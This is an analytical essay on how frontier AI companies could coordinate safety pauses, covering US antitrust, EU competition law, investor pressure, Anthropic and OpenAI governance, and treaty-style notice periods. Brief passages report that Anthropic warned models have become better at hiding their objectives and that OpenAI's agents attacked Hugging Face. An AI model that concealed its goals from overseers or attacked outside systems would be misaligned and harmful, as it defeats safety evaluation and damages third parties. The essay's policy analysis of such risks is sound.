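In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the division wanted the United States to be an AI "giant" but did not want companies to go too far in sharing information and collaborating. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that his team discussed the issue every day.

Officials grew more critical after the waiver request. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on development limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' efforts "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*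 describes the exemption they sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver.

Congress was divided over whether to exempt AI companies from antitrust law. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But in their complaint, filed in September, the subscribers stated that Congress had enacted no exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one.

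The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts in November whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that companies had shown that their own incentives would not keep it safe.

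A third respondent warned against asking agencies to weigh safety against lost competition. Doing so would arguably contradict the engineers' case, and agencies that accepted safety as an excuse might later have to accept other social goals. The respondent still favoured guidance, which agencies can amend or withdraw more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one expert was open to an exemption. The panel was not a representative sample of experts, but its members had more reason than most people to notice if antitrust law plainly permitted a joint slowdown.

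### Whether antitrust is the real obstacle

Some lawyers think companies exaggerate the antitrust problem. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Recent cooperation on research and testing supports this view. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that year that its members would share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

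Felstead thinks fear of regulators may have been one reason the 2025 exercise covered only released models. The companies may also have wanted to protect trade secrets, which an antitrust exemption would not change. Antitrust law mainly obstructs joint limits on development or release. It gives a company no reason to keep weak safeguards or avoid pausing by itself, and a company that cites it to explain anything other than the lack of a joint limit is probably looking for an excuse.

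An exemption could also shelter a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one "a ruse". Leading developers could use a shared pause to spend less on new models, preserve their lead and keep prices high, while telling the public they were preventing a disaster. An article in ProMarket warns that an alliance of large technology companies against AI threats could violate Section 1, particularly if its members share sensitive information without government oversight. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

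These concerns are strongest if the companies choose the limits themselves. The terms of a pause would help show its purpose, since companies would have little reason to include prices or customers in a safety agreement, or to continue it after they had fixed the danger. But even an agreement sincerely meant for safety could favour the established companies that made it, because they would help decide which capabilities were too dangerous for a newcomer to release.

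### Routes to lawful coordination

The available remedies differ in how much protection they would give a joint pause.

| Route | Who must act | Could it cover a joint pause? | Protection against private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised collaboration guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | They could explain when the rule of reason should apply | None, though a judge may find them persuasive |
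| Business review letter | Justice Department, at the companies' request | Yes, if the department accepts a specific plan | None |
| Amended research law | Congress | Yes, if it permits output restrictions for safety | Rule of reason and lower damages |
| Exemption for sharing safety information | Congress | Not by itself | Full protection for the sharing it covers |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The president or a designated official | Possibly, but this is untested | A legal defence |
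| Law requiring a pause | Congress | Yes, without an agreement | Strong protection for obeying the law |

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, with Ferguson dissenting. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that they were working on an update. Felstead wants the new version to describe when a pause would not be illegal per se. New guidelines would also help companies decide which facts they could safely discuss, but would not bind courts.

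In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. This process would suit a pause with a defined trigger and end date, because the department could examine the terms. The department can change its mind later, and customers can still sue. Officials can move quickly when they want to. In March 2020, the antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days.

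The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it could help companies develop a safety test together but not agree to stop work when a model failed it. Felstead proposes allowing output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent procedure with a time limit and outside review. Only specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, would qualify. Congress would in effect be adding an escape clause to antitrust law.

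Felstead also suggests an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law that covers cybersecurity threats. This would help companies assess one another's safeguards, which they need to do before using a competitor clause. They would still need separate permission to agree on a response.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows an arrangement closer to a treaty. The president, or an official acting for the president, may sponsor voluntary agreements between companies after finding conditions that may directly threaten national defence. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the terms gain a defence against antitrust claims, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let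 companies coordinate the supply of masks, ventilators and other medical goods.

An agreement under the Act could give AI companies a shared trigger, a return date and an official to settle disputes. But the government has used this power to increase or direct supplies, and a court might question whether it extends to delaying a technology. The present administration dismissed the exemption request, so it also seems unlikely to sponsor such an agreement.

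Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If it required every frontier developer to stop at a specified capability threshold, companies would be obeying the law and would not need to agree with one another. Amodei's November proposals for legislation, which include a waiting period, take this approach. A law could also bind a developer that would have refused to join a voluntary pact. But Congress, rather than the companies, would then decide the escape terms.

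### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect companies in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching a full agreement. Public announcements can also raise concerns. In 2016 fourteen container shipping lines changed how they announced price increases after the European Commission worried that the announcements helped them coordinate.

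The EU is more open than the United States to weighing other benefits. An agreement that restricts competition can be lawful if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used an earlier version of this exception to approve an agreement among washing-machine manufacturers to stop making or importing their least energy-efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines.

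That agreement is a useful precedent for AI companies that want to withdraw products with poor safeguards. The manufacturers restricted output but continued to compete on price, design and other features. A pause on all frontier models would be harder to justify, because it could suspend competition on capability, the models' most important feature. The companies would also have to show that consumers shared in the benefit, and the harm from a catastrophe that had not happened might be difficult to quantify.

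The Commission has also punished companies for holding back technical progress. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI companies could run into the same problem if they agreed on a common level of safeguards and promised not to exceed it. A shared minimum that left each company free to do better would be much easier to defend.

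## Investor pressure compared with domestic political pressure

Trade escape clauses are designed for pressure on a government that comes mainly from one struggling industry and is expected to ease in time. When imports surge, domestic firms and their workers lobby for protection, and a few years of relief should give the industry time to modernise or shrink. AI companies answer to investors instead of voters, and investors may want a company to keep up for as long as it has rivals.

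### Lobbying for protection

The motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson used the American escape-clause law in roughly the way its drafters intended. A recession and a glut of Japanese motorcycles had brought the company close to bankruptcy. In 1983 President Reagan added 45 percentage points to the tariff on large motorcycles, with the increase set to shrink to 10 points by the fifth year. By 1987 Harley had recovered, the pressure for protection had passed, and the company asked the government to end the extra tariff early. The tariff may not have contributed much to the recovery, because Japanese makers had partly avoided it by fitting slightly smaller engines.

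In textiles, the domestic political pressure for protection did not fade. In 1961 governments negotiated a one-year arrangement, outside Article XIX, to limit trade in cotton textiles. They replaced it with longer arrangements that covered more fibres, and the last quotas ended only in January 2005. The industry's main difficulty was lower wages abroad, which a few years of relief could not change.

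Trade protection also creates opponents. After President Bush raised steel tariffs in 2002, American manufacturers that bought steel complained about their costs. The EU's retaliation list included citrus fruit from Florida, so growers in the state that had decided the previous presidential election also had reason to oppose the tariffs.

### How investors differ

An industry seeking protection has to persuade someone outside it, such as a president deciding on steel tariffs, who normally has no ownership stake in the industry. In an AI company, the executives who decide whether to release a model usually own shares in the company, as do many of the employees who advise them, so they personally lose money if its value falls.

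Leaders who resist investors can also lose their positions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, many of whom expected to sell shares soon, threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute was only partly about safety, so it is weak evidence of how investors would treat a pause. But it shows that directors with full legal control may be unable to exercise it once investors and staff oppose them.

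Investors' demands are less likely to fade than those of an industry, because success raises what investors expect next. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), the commentator who publishes as thezvi, judged this poor growth by the company's standards. Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4 per cent on the news.

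Few organised groups push AI companies towards caution. Paying subscribers want better models, and some have sued over an alleged slowdown. Insurers often make dangerous businesses more careful by charging them more, but Anthropic has warned investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Pension funds that own shares across the economy would lose heavily in such a catastrophe, but they also profit from AI and have little say in any one developer's decisions.

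Employees are probably the closest equivalent to the Florida growers. They are hard to replace, and some have publicly asked for a slower pace. In 2023, though, OpenAI's employees supported the chief executive and the investors against the board.

### Whether the need for capital rules out restraint

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that investor pressure leaves AI companies no real choice. Few backers other than large technology companies can supply the money needed to train a leading model. These backers have little reason to fund a developer that might refuse to sell its model on safety grounds when they could fund a less cautious one. A safety-minded company therefore has to behave like any other business or fall behind the leading developers, and it believes it must stay among them to do useful safety research.

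Safety and profit often coincide, since customers want reliable products. They conflict when companies are racing, because the reward for arriving first can make a risky release worthwhile. Hermle and Leicht concluded that company safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher recalls this prediction in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the Midas Project, the group that complained about GPT-5.3-Codex.

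Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The prediction came true, but it may have done so for reasons other than investor pressure. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A company with no outside shareholders would still face competitors. Karnofsky's main complaint was that the old policy required safeguards nobody could build in time.

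Pressure from investors is hard to separate from pressure from competitors, because investors worry most about a delay when a rival could use it to take the company's customers. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because giving the founders a majority of the votes protects them from investors but does not slow a competitor.

The argument is weakest on investors' leverage. Investors can impose terms much more easily on a company that is short of money than on one that many people want to fund. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because of its legal duty to consider the public. In November, Anthropic sold the shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed.

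By then Anthropic had also shown that it would accept some harm to its business for a principle. It had refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk. In September an appeals court panel upheld the label. Anthropic warned in its filing that it could lose customers over the dispute, Nolan reports, but investors still paid more than the original range. The refusal did not require Anthropic to stop improving its models, however, so investors may have thought the company could withstand the consequences but not those of a long pause.

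### Pressure on judgements of risk

Commercial pressure can weaken a safety policy without anyone overruling it. Karnofsky thought that a unilateral pause, which Anthropic's old policy could require, would greatly harm the company and do little to help the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not believe that Anthropic reached unreasonable conclusions, though he was not a neutral observer.

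Lobbying creates a similar bias in trade, where a struggling industry wants officials to find serious injury. Long terms give American trade commissioners some protection from that lobbying. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it instead removed the consequence that had made an unwelcome finding so damaging. Its staff may now find it easier to report a danger candidly, but their report is also less likely to stop a release.

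Gallagher describes a more blatant case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, saying the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. A later model scored 49 per cent. Musk controlled xAI, so outside shareholders could hardly have forced these decisions on him. A founder whom investors cannot remove can choose to be careful or careless.

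### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects and against its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who uses Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter to explain the difference. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him. The directors of a public benefit corporation could take such doubts into account.

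This balancing duty protects directors who choose restraint but does not require them to choose it. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance. A member of the public who thought Anthropic had lowered a safeguard to please investors could not sue to enforce the duty.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to provide a stronger check. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, the company says the trust generally has authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. But Ortutay explains that the trust alone chooses only three of the seven directors, while other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders expect to control must consent to that director's appointment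 or removal. Gadinis doubts that the trustees could always remove a majority of the directors in a disagreement.

The trust had not filled a majority of the board before the offering either. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written in October, reported three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. One of the trust's seats was vacant, and the chief executive could break a tie.

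The founders have the strongest protection against investors. A company of theirs holds a single Anthropic share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, though not on the trust's directors. Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that the extra votes would help insulate the founders from shareholder pressure (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Most of the business partners that own Anthropic stock hold non-voting shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders lose their control if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

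Investors therefore cannot vote Dario Amodei out over a pause. The trust might struggle to stop him from ending a pause, since Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. So Anthropic has moved power away from investors mostly by giving it to the people who run the company, and their judgement is under the pressure that Karnofsky described.

### What Anthropic told investors and what it can afford

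Anthropic was unusually frank in its warnings to investors. It told them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, which could make their safety harder to measure. These warnings make a later pause easier to defend, because shareholders can't easily complain that they weren't told the technology might be dangerous.

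The message was less helpful on delay. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow development only if the whole industry did too. Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company told investors it would lose to competitors if it failed to do so. An investor who bought shares on that basis would expect Anthropic to keep racing.

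Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that Anthropic has also signed deals requiring it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next twelve months. She expects the company to run through its cash quickly unless it raises more. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, but stresses that Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand before the offering.

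To estimate roughly how long the money might last, suppose a pause halved Anthropic's revenue for a year while its costs stayed at their level in the third quarter of 2026, when its adjusted operating margin was 11 per cent.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash before the share offering | 131 |
| Anthropic's part of the proceeds, before fees | 79 |
| Operating shortfall over the year | −26 |
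| Computing and infrastructure commitments due that year, counted in full | −70 |
| Cash left | 114 |

The true shortfall could be larger, because the adjusted margin leaves out some expenses, or smaller, because some of the $70 billion may already be in the operating costs. Even allowing for these errors, Anthropic could probably survive a year in which it lost half its revenue, but not many such years, because its remaining commitments are several times larger than its cash. In its first safety policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. On these figures, it can afford a fairly long but not indefinite pause.

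Once a company is listed on the stock market, investors judge it daily through its share price. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first major AI lab to go public. Eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced the pause in general releases, and the shares rose. Gadinis thinks listing may also help the public, because listed companies have to answer more questions.

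### OpenAI's restructuring and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. Investors wanted the cap removed. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a $40 billion investment on terms that could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This is better evidence for Hermle and Leicht's argument than the 2023 boardroom dispute, because the investors tied as much as $20 billion to a change in the company's governance.

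OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of it, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, so investors gained more of the profits but not control of the board.

OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it could restructure, and they obtained commitments on safety. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to add safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own rules would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. As written, this is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors to balance the two.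 If OpenAI wanted to lower a safeguard because of a rival, the committee could refuse, however much revenue was at stake.

The committee is less independent in practice than its powers suggest. When OpenAI restructured, all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the corporation's board, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee also relies on the company for much of its information, and the company does not need the committee's approval before a release.

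### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in the summer of 2026, citing its cyber capabilities. The company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

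OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many other Astra workloads also remained paused until they met the new security standard.

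OpenAI did not make the two-week pause or the hold on its largest run depend on what rivals did. It could have looked for a competitor with weaker safeguards and tried to use the marginal risk section of its policy, but it gave no sign of doing so. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

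This counts against the strongest version of Hermle and Leicht's argument. OpenAI depended on investors for enormous sums, yet it stopped some of its most valuable work at its own expense, without waiting for anyone else. The episode also supports a modest claim for safety policies, since OpenAI's policy already called for a halt at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

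But investors had little reason to object to this pause. Work on customer products continued, so OpenAI kept earning money. After the attack on Hugging Face, carrying on as before might have brought lawsuits and regulation that would have cost shareholders more than losing two weeks of training. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident, but acknowledged it had made them more urgent. OpenAI also does not seem to have lost its place in the market by delaying Astra. By late October, Mowshowitz was citing Astra's quality as one reason Anthropic had struggled against its competitors.

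A long pause would be a harder test than a short one. If a company lost 2 per cent of its revenue for each month its rivals moved ahead, a two-week pause would cost it about 1 per cent, and a year-long pause more than a fifth. Customers might also leave faster as the gap between the models widened. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing "across labs and across countries". That suggests he did not expect one company's restraint to be enough.

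### Temporary pressure and protected decision-makers

Some commercial pressure on AI companies is temporary. A company preparing a share offering may want to show investors a new model quickly, but that reason to hurry ends once it has sold the shares. A large customer may need a product by a fixed date. An escape clause that expired after three months could suit such cases, because the company would have less reason to renew it once the pressure had passed. The risk to the public might still be too great to allow the exception.

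Competition among frontier AI companies resembles the textile industry's problem more than Harley-Davidson's. Each new model from a rival renews the pressure, so a company that lowered its safeguards in response would face the same choice at the next release. A time limit on the lower safeguards would do little unless the person deciding whether to renew them had no stake in the decision.

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee come closest to filling that role, but both would need more independence to fill it well. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, which keeps investors from replacing them, but they serve one-year terms, compared with nine years for an American trade commissioner. OpenAI could bar its committee members from sitting on other boards and give them their own staff. Either company could require the consent of its trustees or committee before lowering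 a safeguard because of a rival, and again before extending the exception.

Even a fully protected committee might agree to lower the safeguard, because its members could honestly conclude that a rival's progress had made waiting pointless. Similarly, a trade commissioner with years left to serve may find that an industry has suffered serious injury.

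## Notice periods and reviews compared with AI release cycles

A committee that agrees to lower a safeguard can limit that decision with a notice period, an expiry date and a later review, as treaties do. A notice period gives other parties time to object, offer concessions or prepare. An expiry date restores the original rule unless someone extends the exception, and a review can correct a mistake or an abuse. But treaty drafters chose their time limits for tariffs and weapons programmes, whereas an AI company may release several models in a year.

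### What a delay can achieve

The exit terms of the Paris climate agreement delayed the first American withdrawal long enough for voters to reverse it. President Trump announced the withdrawal on 1 June 2017, but the agreement allowed no exits in its first three years and then required a year's notice. The United States therefore did not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election, and was outside the agreement for only 107 days. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) concludes that the exit terms largely cancelled the withdrawal's effect on the agreement. The result depended on the election, however. When Trump withdrew again in January 2025, the three-year restriction had ended, and the year's notice ran out while he was still in office.

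Huikuri and Shim also examined the exit terms of 2,536 investment treaties, in which pairs of governments promise to protect each other's investors. Some let a government leave at any time, while others bind it for five years to several decades. Democracies that invested abroad tended to seek longer commitments from less democratic partners, which had fewer domestic institutions to hold them to their promises. By the same reasoning, a company whose board rarely resists its executives needs a longer notice period than one with strong internal checks.

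A government can also evade a notice period. When North Korea announced its exit from the NPT in January 2003, it counted the notice it had given ten years earlier. The IAEA's board decided on 12 February to report the matter to the Security Council, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). That was 33 days after the announcement, so a fresh three-month notice would have left the Council about eight weeks before the withdrawal took effect. A company could prevent this by making each notice lapse if the company did not act on it promptly.

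### The steel tariffs of 2002–03

President Bush's steel tariffs took effect on 20 March 2002 and were due to last three years, with a scheduled review. According to USTR's *Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*, a chronology from the US trade representative's office, the EU had already requested consultations on 7 March. The WTO panel began work in July but found the case too complex to finish in six months. It reported on 11 July 2003, and the Appellate Body gave the final ruling on 10 November. The United States lost on all ten of the measures in dispute, but the tariffs had run for more than half their planned term when Bush ended them on 4 December.

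When the US lifted its steel tariffs, the EU was eleven days from retaliating against $2.2 billion of American exports. Patterson (2003), in *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel*, credits the WTO's enforcement system for the decision. The administration denied any connection to the WTO dispute and cited its half-way review of the tariffs. The US International Trade Commission had completed that review on 19 September and found that the tariffs had slightly helped the steel industry and slightly hurt the wider economy, according to Scoop's *U.S. Disagrees With WTO On Steel Duties* (2003).

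Patterson notes that many people doubted the official explanation, since the review was already months old, but the review gave the president a way to end the tariffs without admitting he was giving in. A company that had lowered a safeguard might similarly find restoring it after a scheduled review easier than announcing that the company had made a mistake.

### Treaty times and release intervals

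The two halves of the table below are independent lists. The release intervals run between the dates on which each company announced its models.

| Treaty or trade case | Time | AI developer | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of withdrawal from the NPT | 3 months | OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex (August 2025 to February 2026) | 97, 29, 56 |
| Longest WTO safeguard | 4 years, or 8 with an extension | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 (May 2025 to February 2026) | 75, 111, 73 |
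| US steel tariffs, from taking effect to the final ruling | 600 days | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro (March 2025 to February 2026) | 238, 93 |
| US steel tariffs, from taking effect to removal | 624 days | | |

At these average rates, OpenAI would have announced about ten models while the steel tariffs were in force, Anthropic about seven and Google about four. A ruling that took as long as the steel case would concern a model the company had already replaced several times.

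It is less clear that three months is too long. Some of the releases in the table were modest updates, and Google took almost eight months to move from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. But a company deciding whether to wait may care more about its lead over rivals than about its own release schedule. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that waited three months could therefore lose its whole lead.

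### How often Anthropic changes its policy

Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026.

| Version | Took effect | Days since the last version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | 286 | Complete rewrite, without the old commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April | 37 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research, and clearer statement that Anthropic may pause at any time |
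| 3.2 | 29 April | 27 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | 27 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | 43 | Another revision of the research threshold, and new rules on who sees unredacted Risk Reports |

If every version had needed three months' notice, version 3.0 would have taken effect on 24 May, after Anthropic had revised it twice. Version 3.1 would have taken effect on 2 July, after Anthropic had published two more versions. Staff would have worked under one version while several others were pending.

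But many of the changes were small, and some made the policy stricter. The public gains nothing from delaying a new power for the trust. If the notice rule had covered only changes that might weaken the policy, it would have applied mainly to versions 3.0, 3.3 and 3.4. The notice period for version 3.0 would have ended two days before version 3.3 appeared. The periods for versions 3.3 and 3.4 could have overlapped without conflict because they concerned different thresholds.

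Someone would have to decide which changes weaken the policy, and this can be difficult. Anthropic said that version 3.1 did not significantly change the policy's substance, but one edit specified that "doubling the rate of progress" in AI meant doubling progress itself rather than researchers' productivity. That threshold is harder to reach, since more productive researchers do not necessarily produce proportionally faster progress. Appendix A's duties to delay depend on the threshold, so a reader who had assumed the other meaning could reasonably say that the edit loosened the policy.

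Readers pointed out the ambiguity after version 3.0 took effect, and Anthropic corrected it within 37 days. Outsiders can evidently find real problems within weeks, so if Anthropic had published version 3.0 as a draft with 60 days' notice, it could have made the correction before adopting the policy.

Anthropic's regular reviews are slower. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report, which must describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards, including temporary ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists the changes to the policy since the previous report. However, a report's cutoff date can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic lowered a safeguard the day after the cutoff, it might not have to report the change for about seven months. At the pace in the first table, it would have announced two or three more models by then. A significantly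 more capable model requires its own risk analysis sooner, but that analysis does not have to list every change to the safeguards.

### What a company can undo

A government can lift a tariff in a day, but that does not undo all the harm. WTO rulings generally apply only to the future, so nobody compensated foreign steelmakers for the sales they lost while the American tariffs were in force.

Trade negotiators wrote emergency rules that let governments act quickly, but mainly in ways they can largely reverse. Under the Agreement on Safeguards, a government may act before it finishes its investigation if delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. This provisional relief can last no more than 200 days. It should take the form of a tariff, which the government must refund if the investigation does not find that imports caused or threatened serious injury.

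A company that publishes a model's weights cannot reverse that decision. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies kept circulating even though Meta asked websites to remove them. A company that released a model openly because it believed a rival was careless could not restore its safeguards if it was wrong.

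A hosted model gives the developer much more control because it stays on the developer's own computers. In 2024 Anthropic described plans to retrain its filters quickly after someone found a way around them, and to adjust the model's instructions if it could not repair a filter at once. A company with such a system could restore a relaxed filter within hours or days, but it could not take back dangerous instructions that a user had already copied. A rival might also have trained its own model on the hosted model's answers (distillation).

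An advantage gained during a lapse can outlast it. A company that skips a safety delay may use its new model to speed up research, attract customers and raise money, and it keeps those gains after restoring the safeguard. The Soviet Union likewise kept what it had learned from its 1961 nuclear tests when it signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty two years later.

These differences are a reason to base the notice period on how hard a step is to undo. A company might need to give only a few weeks' notice before relaxing a filter on a hosted model, but several months before publishing weights or starting to build a successor with a model whose safety is still in doubt.

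### Whether speed defeats notice

The simplest objection to any notice period is that AI develops too quickly for one. By the time the period ended, the rival model that prompted the notice might be obsolete, and the company that waited might have lost its customers. On this view, no company would agree to a useful notice period, or keep to it under pressure.

The objection is right about formal litigation, but many of the responses that notice allows take far less time than a WTO case. The EU asked for consultations two days after Bush announced the steel tariffs. A developer accused of having weak safeguards could probably say within days whether the accusation was wrong, though it might need longer to produce evidence it was willing to share.

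Waiting also costs a company more when it wants to release a model that its policy would otherwise hold back, because it loses sales every week. A company that plans to relax a filter on a model already on sale can keep selling the model during the notice period.

Anthropic recently postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz, the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. OpenAI also paused training for two weeks. These cases show that the companies can bear delays of weeks, but both chose when to stop and for how long, so neither case shows that a company would obey a fixed period while a rival was overtaking it.

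Public notice could also help malicious users by telling them when a company will weaken a safeguard, such as a biological weapons filter. The company could avoid this by giving the details in confidence to an outside reviewer and the rival, and publishing only a general statement until the change took effect.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei has proposed a delay that fits the technology more closely. His proposal, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, would require a developer that has trained a significantly more capable frontier model to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without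 human intervention or understanding.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, as an experiment. Häggström, a mathematician who wants the company to stop altogether, calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would give the world only 84 more days, even if all progress stopped during the waits.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. The delays are short because researchers would keep making progress with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If the older model lets them work at 80 per cent of the speed they could reach with the new one, they would do 48 days' worth of work in a 60-day wait and lose 12. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they would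 lose 30.

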